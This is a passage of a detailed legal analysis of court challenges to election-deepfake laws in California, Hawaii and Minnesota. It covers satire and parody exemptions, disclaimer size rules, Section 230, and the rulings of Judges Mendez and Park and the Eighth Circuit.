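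California's effort to pass the laws was under way before Kohls posted his video. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) cites a version of AB 2655 from February 2024, five months earlier. John Mendez, the judge in the case, did write that the legislature enacted AB 2839 in response to Kohls's work and other deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers say that the legislature, in coordination with Newsom's office, removed an exemption for satire from AB 2839 and replaced it with a labelling rule.

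### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 barred any "person, committee, or other entity" from knowingly distributing certain deceptive media with actual malice. It applied to paid or authorised ads and any other public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the counting of votes. It therefore covered unpaid posts on X, which AB 2355 did not.

The definition of "materially deceptive content" had a reasonable-viewer test. It covered audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified by digital means so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Minor edits, such as changes to brightness or background noise, did not count. The media also had to show one of these things:

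- a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do, if this was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
- an elections official or elected official falsely saying or doing something in connection with a California election, if this was reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result without justification;
- voting machines, ballots, polling places or other election equipment in a materially false way, if this carried the same risk to confidence.

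The election window closed on election day for fakes of candidates and 60 days later for fakes of elections officials or equipment. For the November 2024 presidential election, it opened on 8 July, 120 days before the vote. Kohls posted his video within that window, but the law was not yet in force.

A candidate, a campaign committee, an elections official or any "recipient" of the media could sue. Recipients included anyone who had seen or heard it. Plaintiffs could seek an injunction, damages and legal fees, and could also sue a person who knowingly republished the media. They had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

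Satire and parody were exempt if they carried a notice. For a video, it read: "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters no smaller than the largest other text. The law separately prohibited removing it.

This size rule made the exemption almost useless to Kohls. Campaign ads often display a name or slogan in very large letters, and the eleven-word notice would take up several lines at that size. Kohls told the court that it would obstruct his whole frame, and Judge Mendez accepted that it would make the video almost unviewable. A satirist could use smaller captions to get a smaller notice, but a parody has to resemble the kind of ad it imitates. California's older deepfake law, AB 972, exempts satire without requiring a notice.

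The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, like Wiley Rein, wrongly says that AB 2839 "contains no exception for satire and parody". The law exempted satirists who displayed the notice. The mistake is understandable, because the notice covered up the video, which made the exemption of little use to the person who made it.

### Defamation and fraud

Judge Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in Sacramento, ruled on AB 2839 twice. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), issued on 2 October without a hearing, blocked almost all of the law while the case continued. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian who blogs about politics and culture, then joined the case. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Judge Mendez ruled for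 the satirists on 29 August in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

The state set out its fullest defence between the two rulings, in the Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025). It argued, among other things, that the First Amendment does not protect defamation or fraud and that much of what AB 2839 prohibited was one or the other. The law required malice, the same mental state a public figure must prove in a libel case. The state also relied on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to obtain a farm's records or a job there. The court reasoned that the Constitution does not protect a lie that causes a legally recognised harm or brings the liar a material gain. The state argued that a candidate gains votes by circulating a fake video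 of an opponent.

Judge Mendez answered that AB 2839 covered far more than defamation and fraud. A defamation claim requires harm to a reputation, but AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and harm to "electoral prospects" was enough. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury, and AB 2839 required neither. He thought the most significant difference was who could sue. Defamation law gives a claim to the person defamed, but AB 2839 gave one to almost anybody who came across the video, which he said let them act as "a censorship czar". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, compared AB 2839 to rules against impersonating officials or misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that the law swept "more broadly" than those rules.

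He was right about this. The state showed that some of the videos covered by AB 2839 would be defamatory, but not that the law was limited to defamation. Its argument about votes would also let a state punish nearly every campaign lie, since nearly all of them are attempts to gain votes, even though courts had already ruled against state bans on false campaign statements.

The October ruling also contains a weaker argument. Judge Mendez cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to argue that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. Under *Sullivan*, a government cannot punish libel against itself, but an individual official can win damages by proving actual malice, and a candidate depicted in a deepfake is an individual. Mendez did not repeat the argument in August.

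### Viewpoint and the challenge to the whole law

The plaintiffs asked the judge to strike down all of AB 2839, not just to protect their own videos. California replied that such a challenge is hard to win. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media laws, the challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The state said the October ruling had concentrated on satire and overlooked the law's other uses. It listed some that it considered legitimate, against defamatory videos, deepfakes by foreign governments, and robocalls in a politician's fake voice that tell people not to vote.

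That was a reasonable criticism of the October ruling, which contains little about such cases. In August, Judge Mendez gave a different reason for disregarding the count. AB 2839 punished fakes that might harm a candidate or that undermined confidence in an election, but not fakes that might help a candidate or that increased confidence. He called these distinctions viewpoint discrimination and relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid even if it has legitimate uses.

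This reasoning also creates a difficulty for legislators in other states. Requiring harm to a candidate narrows a deepfake law, which ought to help it in court, but it also makes the law one-sided. Hawaii's Act 191 had a similar requirement. A legislature could avoid the problem by covering any fake likely to mislead voters, including flattering ones, but it would then restrict more speech.

Judge Mendez also found that AB 2839 favoured some speakers over others. Candidates who made fakes of themselves could use a disclaimer, as could broadcasters, but he wrote that speakers such as Kohls were "categorically barred". That overstates the difference, because satirists could also use a disclaimer. The stronger objection is that their disclaimer was unusable.

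### Counter-speech and other alternatives

Both sides accepted that AB 2839 had to satisfy strict scrutiny, and Judge Mendez agreed with California on the first half of the test, that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. He cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire and the state's expert evidence that political deepfakes can confuse people, influence their votes or discourage them from voting.

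California lost on the second half of the test, which required it to use the least restrictive means. Judge Mendez pointed to existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, and in August he described several less restrictive options. The state could prohibit only false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting, or restrict demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. It could allow only harmed candidates to sue, as AB 972 already does. It could also leave the speech unregulated and fund public education about AI.

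He most favoured counter-speech, which means answering a false video with a true account of it. The Attorney General had argued that this does not work for deepfakes because they spread faster than corrections, partly through private groups and encrypted messages that officials cannot see, and because they are "sticky", meaning they continue to influence people who know they are fake. The state also considered defamation law inadequate because it does little about damage to public confidence in an election.

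The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and Grok, X's chatbot, were already working on a large scale. Judge Mendez concluded that California had "no substantial evidence" that such alternatives were unworkable. Because the state had the burden of proof, the plaintiffs did not have to show that they were enough. But the passage Mendez quoted from the expert is about whether people are adopting these tools, and wide adoption does not show that a correction reaches viewers of a fake before they vote.

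The state's evidence that deepfakes keep influencing people who know they are false weakens its defense of the label on satire. If that evidence is right, labeling a satirical deepfake won't prevent much harm. In its brief, the state lists "labeling or debunking" together as remedies that cannot undo the damage, but two pages later it defends the label on satire as a way to keep voters from being misled. Both positions can be right only if a label seen during the video works much better than a correction seen afterwards, and the state does not develop that argument in its brief.

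### Would the label kill the joke?

California denied that AB 2839 forced satirists to say anything. It argued that most satire fell outside the law because no reasonable person would take it for a real recording, as with Donald Trump's face on Superman's body, Harris crossing the Delaware in George Washington's place, or Newsom taking the first step on the moon. By that standard, Spencer Pratt as Batman would also have fallen outside the law. The state added that a satirist with a borderline video could include the notice and be certain of escaping liability.

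The state also thought the notice would do little harm to the humour, since parody usually depends on the audience recognising it as parody. It argued for "exacting scrutiny", the test courts apply to campaign finance disclosure rules, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny. Under that test, a rule must be proportionate to an important purpose but need not be the least restrictive option.

Judge Mendez rejected each of these points. He held that strict scrutiny applied because a satirist is engaged in creative expression, unlike a donor who fills in a disclosure form. In October he had added that the notice would fail even the lenient test, since in many videos it would fill the screen and drown out the message. In August he compared it with a health warning in a Ninth Circuit case, which was too large at 20 per cent of an advertisement. He also rejected the argument that the notice was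 optional, writing that anyone who makes AI satire would feel compelled to add it to avoid being sued. He concluded that a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire "would kill the joke."

That sentence combines two objections. One is that a notice of the required size hides the picture, and California never had a good answer to it. The other is that labeling a joke makes it less funny, however small the lettering. That is true of some satire, particularly the deadpan kind, but the Harris video is poor evidence for it. Kohls put the word "PARODY" in capitals in his own title and evidently did not think this spoiled the video. His choice suggests that a modest label would have done this joke very little harm, but it does not justify a compulsory notice, because a person who chooses a label can also choose where to put it and how to phrase it.

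Musk's post is the best argument for California's label requirement. Kohls put his label in the video's title, and Musk left it out when he shared the video, so a post with more than 100 million views carried no warning. The state argued that a notice inside the video would have remained when it was shared. This is a good reason to require a label in the frame, but it does not explain why the label must be as large as the biggest word on the screen.

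The parties also disputed whether the plaintiffs' videos needed the label at all, since the law did not apply to obvious satire. Judge Mendez found that it did apply to the videos, because ordinary people had mistaken such videos for real ones. California had already argued that the test is what a hypothetical reasonable viewer would believe, not whether some people were fooled. Libel cases about satire use the same test. The August ruling does not fully address that argument. Judge Mendez wrote that content need only "falsely appear … authentic", omitting the words "to a reasonable person" from his quotation.

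When California opposed the preliminary injunction in 2024, however, it told the court that a voter who came across the Harris video could have thought it was real. The state said this to show that deepfakes are dangerous, but the statement made it difficult to argue later that the law did not apply to Kohls.

### Vagueness

The contradiction came up again at the hearing on 5 August 2025, when Judge Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 applied to the Harris video and the lawyer took no position. The judge treated this as strong evidence that the law was too vague. He acknowledged that every law has doubtful cases, but this video had started the dispute, and the state could not say whether it was legal.

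He also objected to the phrase "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's "electoral prospects". A satirist's AI video of a candidate calling for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants might please the candidate's supporters and offend other voters, so whether it does harm depends on who sees it. People who post such videos cannot know in advance whether they will hurt the candidate, and an official or an angry viewer could decide that to suit their own politics.

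California replied that people know whether they have altered a video and whether it shows a candidate saying something false. The knowledge and malice requirements would protect anyone who made an honest mistake. Courts already decide in libel cases what a reasonable reader would take as fact, and they identify parody in intellectual property disputes.

These points somewhat weaken the claim that "materially deceptive" is vague. Reasonable-person tests are common in American law, and Judge Mendez did not say that they are unconstitutional in themselves. But the points do little to answer his objection about electoral prospects. Kohls knew that Harris had not spoken his lines, but he could not have known from that whether the video would lose her votes.

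### What remained of the law

A judge who finds part of a law unconstitutional can sometimes sever that part and keep the rest, and AB 2839 had a clause providing for this. In October, Judge Mendez left in force only a rule for audio-only recordings, which required a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and at two-minute intervals. He thought that requirement reasonable on its face. The result was odd because the rule was a condition for exempting candidates' fakes of themselves from a ban that was no longer enforceable. He also wrote that month that a sufficiently narrow labelling requirement "could pass constitutional muster".

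The state took up that suggestion and asked the judge to remove only the rule on the size of the letters, so that satirists would still have to add a notice but could make it small. He refused in August, reasoning that what remained would require a label on satire but not on serious fakes, which are arguably more harmful. He also struck down the audio rule because it singled out candidates.

Judge Mendez's reasoning makes sense only if the main ban is already gone. As the legislature wrote it, the statute banned serious fakes outright in most cases, so people were not free to post them without a label. Once the ban fell for other reasons, he was right that a label requirement for satirists alone would be hard to justify. The August ruling therefore does not settle whether a state could require a small label on every realistic election deepfake, including satirical ones. But he held that strict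 scrutiny applies to a compulsory notice on satire, so such a law would be difficult to defend in his court.

The final injunction stops Bonta and Weber from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", so it formally protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. It doesn't directly bind a candidate or offended viewer who wants to sue a different satirist, and a state judge would not have to follow a federal trial judge's opinion. But anyone who sued would have to contend with the federal court's detailed ruling that the whole law violates both the First Amendment and California's free speech clause.

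### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 failed for a reason unrelated to humour. It covered social networks, video sites, search engines and other platforms with at least a million users in California. A platform had to give people a way to report deceptive election media and respond within 36 hours. It then had to decide whether the item met a definition much like AB 2839's and, if so, remove or label it, depending on the content and the date. Candidates and officials who disliked the outcome could ask a court to order the platform to comply.

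X Corp., which owns X, and the video site Rumble sued under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information somebody else supplied. If a user posts a libel on X, the victim can generally sue the user but not X. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws. Courts have long held that it covers a platform's decisions about whether to publish, edit or remove what its users post.

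AB 2655 made platforms answerable in court for those decisions, and Judge Mendez held that Section 230 overrode it. He also rejected the law's demand for a reporting system, relying on a second part of Section 230 that protects services that give users technical means of restricting objectionable material. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) quotes him describing the law as the state's "preferred content-moderation scheme" backed by the threat of expensive litigation.

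He entered judgment for Rumble on this ground on 20 August 2025, so he did not consider its free speech arguments. Eight days later he declined to rule on the challenges to AB 2655 by Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, because California had agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an online service. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the court "did not address that law", which is true of Kohls's claims, but the court did rule on the platforms' claims.

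Section 230 would not have helped Kohls against AB 2839, because he made the video himself. It could help people who repost a satirist's work, since it protects any "provider or user" of an online service. Someone in Musk's position might argue that the video was information provided by another person. Judge Mendez did not consider that question in either of his rulings on AB 2839.

### The appeal

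California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the case is before the Ninth Circuit as No. 25-6138. In January 2026 Bonta asked the court to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The state did not appeal the 2024 preliminary injunction against AB 2839, and the issues the plaintiffs list in this appeal all concern AB 2655, so the ruling on satire labels appears to be unchallenged.

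The state's main argument, as X Corp. quotes it, is that under AB 2655 "platforms have no editorial discretion" over the material the law covers. The state reasons that the law does not treat platforms as publishers, because a publisher chooses what to publish and a platform that has to remove a video has no choice. The state adds that AB 2655 does not make platforms search for deepfakes, and that a platform would be liable for disobeying a statute rather than for a publishing decision.

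X Corp. replies that taking away a publisher's choice is the clearest example of what Section 230 prohibits. If a duty to obey the law were enough to avoid the section, it would never bar a claim under any statute, yet the Ninth Circuit has applied it to such claims several times. On whether platforms must search for content, the company points to a clause that requires them to find and remove copies of a reported fake using "state-of-the-art techniques". These replies are persuasive. A platform would also have to judge for itself whether a video met the definition, and the state's own lawyer could not determine whether the Harris video met a nearly identical definition.

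California also likened AB 2655 to laws that forbid bookshops to sell child sexual abuse material. The free speech groups FIRE and TechFreedom object in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) that the First Amendment protects most political deepfakes but not such material. They add that courts have used Section 230 to block state laws even when the content is unlawful.

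Rumble, the Babylon Bee, Rickert and Kohls also want the Ninth Circuit to hold that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents all but Kohls, argues that the law discriminates by content and viewpoint, compels speech and is too vague. FIRE and TechFreedom contend that California has no evidence of a deepfake changing an American election. They say AB 2655 would even require the removal of a video in which an AI copy of a candidate reads the candidate's own written words. The example is a good one because the video would be fabricated but its message would be true, though such a video might not always meet the law's other conditions.

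The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), together with the First Amendment Coalition, and the Liberty Justice Center also filed outside briefs on the plaintiffs' side. The Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) argues that counter-speech is still an effective remedy. The brief most concerned with humour, history professor Jordan Dorney's *Brief of Professor Jordan Dorney as Amicus Curiae* (2026), places deepfake satire in a tradition of "nobly false" political speech that runs from ancient Greece and Rome through American newspaper cartoons. It notes that George III and George IV dealt with unflattering cartoons by buying up whole editions and the printing plates. This history shows that political satire has long used invention and impersonation. It is less useful in answering legislators' concern that people will mistake a deepfake for a real recording,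 because nobody made that mistake with an engraving of the king.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Ninth Circuit had heard oral argument or decided the appeal. If it agrees with Judge Mendez about Section 230, it won't need to consider the First Amendment, and its decision will protect platforms but leave the rights of the people who make the videos unresolved. A win on Section 230 would still be risky for California, because the judges would then have to address the free speech arguments or send them back to Judge Mendez, who has already accepted most of them in the case of AB 2839.

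## Hawaii and Minnesota: two laws with no satire exemption

California's law had a satire exemption, though the size of the required label made it nearly useless. Hawaii and Minnesota passed election deepfake laws with no satire exemption. Officials in both states told federal judges that the satirists who sued had nothing to fear, because the laws covered only media that a reasonable person would believe. On 30 January 2026, a judge in Honolulu rejected that argument and struck down Hawaii's law. Ten days later, a federal appeals court accepted part of the argument and left Minnesota's law in force. The appeals court did not decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

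### What Act 191 prohibited

Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, signed Act 191 in July 2024. The Act barred people from distributing materially deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of hurting a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people vote. It applied only to advertisements, but defined them to include almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question, even by implication, and took a side. An unpaid Facebook post or a text message to a friend could therefore count.

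A first offence was a petty misdemeanor. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, gives the maximum penalty as a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail, rising to $2,000 and a year for a second violation. Distributing the media with intent to cause violence or bodily harm was a felony. The state's Campaign Spending Commission could also impose fines. The person depicted could sue for damages, as could any organisation representing voters whom the media were likely to deceive.

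The Act had exemptions for broadcasters and online services but not for satirists, whose only protection was a disclaimer stating that the media had been manipulated by technical means and showed something that did not happen. California's notice at least identified the work as satire or parody, whereas Hawaii required the same warning on satire as on fraudulent media.

The Motion Picture Association, whose members include Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros, asked Hawaii's legislators to exempt "parody and satire", but they did not. The state's Office of the Public Defender also criticised the bill. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the satirists who later sued, reports both objections in its announcement *Hawaii court blocks state’s satire censorship law* (2026).

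### Could the satire fool a reasonable viewer?

The Babylon Bee, one of the winners in California, sued Hawaii on 4 June 2025. Its co-plaintiff was Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who posts about politics and religion to about 7,500 Facebook followers. The Bee planned to publish altered images of Hawaii candidates like the ones it already makes of national politicians. O'Brien opposed Green's re-election and wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing him. She also wanted to post images of Green holding up signs announcing the end of free speech and a labelling rule for satire.

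People who challenge a law before anyone has enforced it against them must show standing, meaning a real stake in the case. In the Ninth Circuit, they must show that the law arguably covers what they plan to say and that they face a credible threat of enforcement. Hawaii argued that the Bee had no standing because it calls its own work satire, which no reasonable viewer could take for fact. If that were right, the law's definition would already exclude satire as fully as an exemption could.

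Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed in her *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She pointed out that people had mistaken the Bee's headlines for real news, that fact-checkers had examined them and that some had later come true. She thought O'Brien's images would "easily" meet the test because they looked so much like Green. The Act had no explicit or implicit exception for satire, so she thought it could apply to satire, especially when an image closely imitates the original.

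Her reasoning about O'Brien's images is thin. The Act's test was whether viewers would believe that Green had done what the picture showed, not whether it looked like him, and few people would believe that a governor had posed with a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled". The fake Trump endorsement is a better example. Trump often endorses candidates, so a realistic image of him endorsing Green would look ordinary to viewers who didn't know that Green is a Democrat. Because the plaintiffs needed only an arguable reading of the law, that image was probably enough to give O'Brien standing.

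Hawaii's officials argued that the Act did not cover the plaintiffs' satire, but they never promised not to enforce it against them, and Judge Park treated this as a credible threat of enforcement. Even a promise might not have removed the threat, because candidates and voter organisations could seek a court order themselves by showing that injury or deception was likely. The state also argued that O'Brien was in no danger because she had said she would not post the images while the law was in force. Judge Park replied that staying silent out of a well-founded fear of prosecution is itself an injury.

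### Why Judge Park struck down the Act

Hawaii had conceded that the Act regulated speech based on its subject, which was enough to trigger strict scrutiny. Judge Park found that the Act also discriminated between speakers, because it exempted broadcasters, cable and satellite companies, and some online services. By her reasoning, such exemptions also make other states' laws harder to defend, though legislators usually add them to protect companies that only carry someone else's ad.

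Park treated the disclaimer as compelled speech. The state called it a safe harbour, but satirists who relied on it had to change the message and effect of their work. She quoted Judge Mendez's line from the California case that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", which The Federalist wrongly credits to her. Mendez also considered how much of the screen California's notice would fill. Park did not rely on the size of Hawaii's notice, so her objection applies to small labels too, although a state could still try to show that a small label meets strict scrutiny.

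Judge Park was more cautious than Mendez about viewpoint discrimination. California's law covered only fakes that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. Hawaii's also covered any fake that might change how people vote, including a flattering one, so Park found no viewpoint discrimination in the text. She expected it in practice, because a candidate will not sue over a fake that wins votes. Her prediction is realistic, but it is a doubtful test of a law's neutrality. People also sue for libel only over statements that hurt them, and Hawaii's attorney general could have acted against flattering fakes.

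The state argued that the Act was mostly aimed at speech the First Amendment does not protect. Judge Park answered, much as Mendez had, that defamation and fraud usually require actual harm, not just a risk of it. The state had also conceded that "much of what Act 191 restricts would also constitute unprotected defamation", which suggested to her that existing defamation law could deal with much of the problem.

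She accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, though the evidence for it came from the state's experts and not the legislature. The record did not show whether legislators had considered any deepfake that had affected an election, and it contained no research that clearly supported their finding that deepfakes could lead to election violence. The experts cited studies suggesting that political deepfakes can confuse voters, reduce trust in news on social media and lead people to dismiss real evidence.

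The Act failed because Judge Park thought the state had less restrictive ways to protect voters. She discussed four:

- answering a fake with accurate information, whether from the state or through crowd-sourced fact-checking;
- teaching voters to recognise deceptive political media;
- enforcing existing laws, including one against knowingly spreading false information about how to vote or about a candidate's withdrawal;
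- limiting lawsuits to candidates whom unprotected false speech had actually harmed.

The experts disagreed most about counter-speech. Hawaii's expert argued against it, as California had, by citing the speed and lasting influence of deepfakes. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation has the same properties, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces how much people share and engage with it. Judge Park concluded that counter-speech "appears to be" workable "despite the competing evidence", but did not explain why the plaintiffs' expert was more convincing.

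In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomes this part of the ruling and traces the idea to *Whitney v. California*, a Supreme Court case from the 1920s. The passage he quotes recommends more speech "if there be time" to expose a falsehood. Hawaii's Act applied from February to November, and for most of that period there would have been time to expose a false ad before the vote. A law limited to the last few days before a vote would be harder to defeat on this ground.

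Judge Park had better evidence on education. Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with stronger media skills are more likely to spot political deepfakes and less likely to believe them. The expert's only reservation was that teaching these skills would cost more than a ban, but the Supreme Court has held that a state may not restrict speech merely to be efficient. Education does work slowly, though, and a good imitation can still fool a voter who has taken a course.

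She also found the Act too broad. It did not define "digital technology", so even a small edit to a photograph might count. At a hearing in December 2025, the state's lawyer conceded that the Act applied to a private message seen by one person. A resident who sent a friend a doctored picture of a candidate might have broken the law, if the picture met the Act's other conditions.

Finally, Judge Park held that the Act was too vague because its risk standard left speakers to estimate whether a post might harm a candidate or change votes. She did not hold that the words "reasonable viewer" were vague. This matters for Minnesota's law, which has a reasonable-viewer test but depends on the speaker's intent rather than on risk.

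The injunction permanently bars state officials, including the attorney general and the Campaign Spending Commission, from enforcing the Act against anyone, whereas the California injunction protects only the plaintiffs. Judge Park issued it three days before the Act was due to apply to the 2026 election. It is unclear whether Hawaii appealed. A state normally has 30 days to appeal a judgment. Calvert's article of 18 March doesn't mention an appeal, but that is only weak evidence that there was none.

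### Minnesota's definition and penalties

Minnesota passed its law in May 2023. Chief Judge Steven Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, sets out the original text. A deepfake is a recording, image or other "technological representation of speech or conduct" so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows something a person really said or did. It was a crime to disseminate one if all of these conditions applied:

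- the person knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deepfake;
- the dissemination took place within 90 days before an election;
- the individual depicted had not consented;
- the person intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.

Legislators changed the dates in 2024. The law now applies during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins. Colloton describes these periods as additions to the original window, but FindLaw lists only the two new ones, which would mean they replaced it. Anyone planning a satirical video for the autumn may want to check the current text, because absentee voting starts much less than 90 days before a general election.

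A first offence can bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The five-year prison term that the law's opponents often cite applies only to repeat offenders. Under the 2024 amendments, state and local candidates who break the law also forfeit their nomination or office and cannot later be appointed to an office. The attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person depicted and a candidate likely to be harmed can also ask a court to stop someone from disseminating the deepfake.

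Minnesota's law is harsher than Hawaii's in that its text does not let people avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. But it is also narrower, because it requires proof of intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, whereas Hawaii's law punished recklessness about a risk. Most political satirists would like to influence an election if they could, so the intent requirement protects few of them, and the rest have to rely on the law's definition of a deepfake.

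### Kohls, Franson and a single video

Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody, challenged the law on 27 September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House. Franson had shared Elon Musk's post of the video, in which he did not mention that it was a parody. As an elected official, she could also lose her office under the new penalty. They asked for a preliminary injunction on First Amendment grounds.

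Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, opposed the challenge to the state's law partly with statements from two experts, who both concluded that counter-speech was not enough to deal with deepfakes. One of them, Professor Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT in preparing his statement, which cited a journal article that did not exist. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole statement and reminded Ellison of his "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for checking what he files. That left Minnesota with one expert statement on whether counter-speech is enough, the issue that decided the California and Hawaii cases.

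On 10 January 2025, Judge Provinzino still denied the preliminary injunction, without ruling on the law's constitutionality. She held that Kohls had no standing because he labelled his videos as parody, which took them outside the law's definition of a deepfake. Franson had standing but had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld both parts of her decision. Judge Colloton wrote for a unanimous panel that a parody label indicates that viewers should not take a video's statements as actual facts. He concluded that Kohls's labelled videos "are not deep fakes under the statute", so Kohls faced no threat of prosecution for them.

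Kohls had two other arguments for standing, and both failed for lack of evidence. He said he also posted videos without a parody label, but he had not given the trial court any examples. He also argued that the law would reduce his income by discouraging other people from sharing his work. But users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he offered no evidence that Minnesota's law had deterred anyone from sharing it.

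Minnesota's officials went further in the case of Franson's repost, arguing that no reasonable person would believe the Harris video was real even without a label. This is the clearest version of the claim that a reasonable-viewer test makes a satire exemption unnecessary, because it relies on the joke's content rather than a notice. It is hard to believe that a candidate would call herself "the ultimate diversity hire" in her own campaign ad, even if the voice sounds like hers.

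Colloton rejected the argument, partly because of the state's own evidence. Its expert had testified that deepfake videos are so plausible that "users often cannot tell whether they are real or not". The panel also relied on evidence that US senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Governor Gavin Newsom thought the Harris video realistic. Klobuchar had complained that it could confuse the public. Neither politician appears to have believed that Harris said the words, so their complaints show only that the imitation was good.

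Franson had standing because the law arguably covered her repost. But she had voted for the law and waited sixteen months after the legislature passed it to ask for an injunction. She argued that the delay should be measured from the 2024 amendments. Colloton replied that the amendments had not changed the basic ban, which had exposed her to criminal penalties since 2023. She also argued that losing free speech rights even briefly counts as irreparable harm. He answered that people who want a preliminary injunction still have to act with reasonable diligence.

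The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the panel that they wanted guidance on the constitutional question. Colloton declined to give it because the delay was enough to decide the appeal. He said the trial court could probably have reached a final ruling in the year since its first decision if the plaintiffs had not agreed to pause the case while they appealed. In Hawaii, the Babylon Bee and O'Brien also sued long after the state's law had passed, but they asked for a final judgment and got one in less than eight months.

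### What a parody label does to the definition

On 9 March, the plaintiffs asked all the active judges of the Eighth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the panel invented a "labeled-as-parody exception". The statute doesn't mention labels, and its test depends only on how realistic the recording is. Kohls's label was in the YouTube title, not in the video itself, and the petition argues that words beside a video cannot make the video less realistic.

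The panel's reading is defensible because the statute's test is what a reasonable person would believe, and people normally see a video together with its title. The *Hustler* case also depended on what readers could reasonably understand the mock ad to mean. But Colloton explained the reading in only a few sentences and did not say what kind of label is sufficient. A satirist cannot tell from the opinion whether a hashtag would be enough, or the name of a well-known satirical site, or a notice that appears only when someone opens the full description.

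In effect, the panel gave Minnesota an exemption for labelled satire that its legislature had not written. It is less demanding than California's, because Kohls needed only a word in a title, not a notice that filled the screen. But it protects only labelled posts, so Franson may have committed a crime by sharing the same video from an account that had left the label out, even though Kohls's own post was lawful.

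The panel's reasoning may also apply to ads that aren't satire. An "AI-generated" label on a serious attack ad could tell viewers that the candidate never said the words. If a parody label takes a video outside the definition, a clear AI label probably would too. Minnesota's ban, whose text makes no allowance for labels, would then work much like a disclosure law.

In the petition, Kohls argued mainly about standing. He said he needed to show only that the law *arguably* covered his videos, and that the panel had wrongly decided whether it *actually* did. He cited decisions from six other federal appeals courts that apply the easier test, including the one Judge Park followed in Hawaii. The difference between the tests partly explains the contrast between the two states. Judge Park accepted the satirists' reading of Hawaii's law because it was plausible, whereas the Eighth Circuit chose its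 own reading of Minnesota's.

The easier test makes more sense for satirists, because an acquittal does not undo an investigation or a trial. Liberty Justice Center's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), a brief supporting the petition, says "the process is the punishment". Minnesota's courts also have the final say on what a Minnesota statute means, so they do not have to follow a federal court's reading. A county attorney could still file charges over a labelled video, although Ellison's office would find it difficult to do so after winning on the opposite argument.

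The petition's warning that Minnesota could amend the law to punish labelled parody is less convincing, because legislators could repeal an express exemption just as easily. On 1 April, the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case and gave no reason, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The headline is misleading, because the courts had denied only the preliminary injunction and the lawsuit continues.

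### Whether the definition can replace an exemption

A reasonable-viewer test is enough to protect satire that nobody would believe, such as a depiction of Spencer Pratt as Batman. The test is harder to apply to satire that looks and sounds real, because the result depends on what "realistic" refers to.

If "realistic" refers to technical quality, a good voice clone or a photographic face is enough to qualify, and most AI satire made with current tools is at risk. Judge Park reasoned this way about O'Brien's images. If it refers to the whole message, viewers are also expected to notice that no candidate would say such things, and much realistic-looking satire is safe. Minnesota's officials took this view of the Harris video. The state's statute supports both readings, because it describes a recording "so realistic" that a person would believe what it shows.

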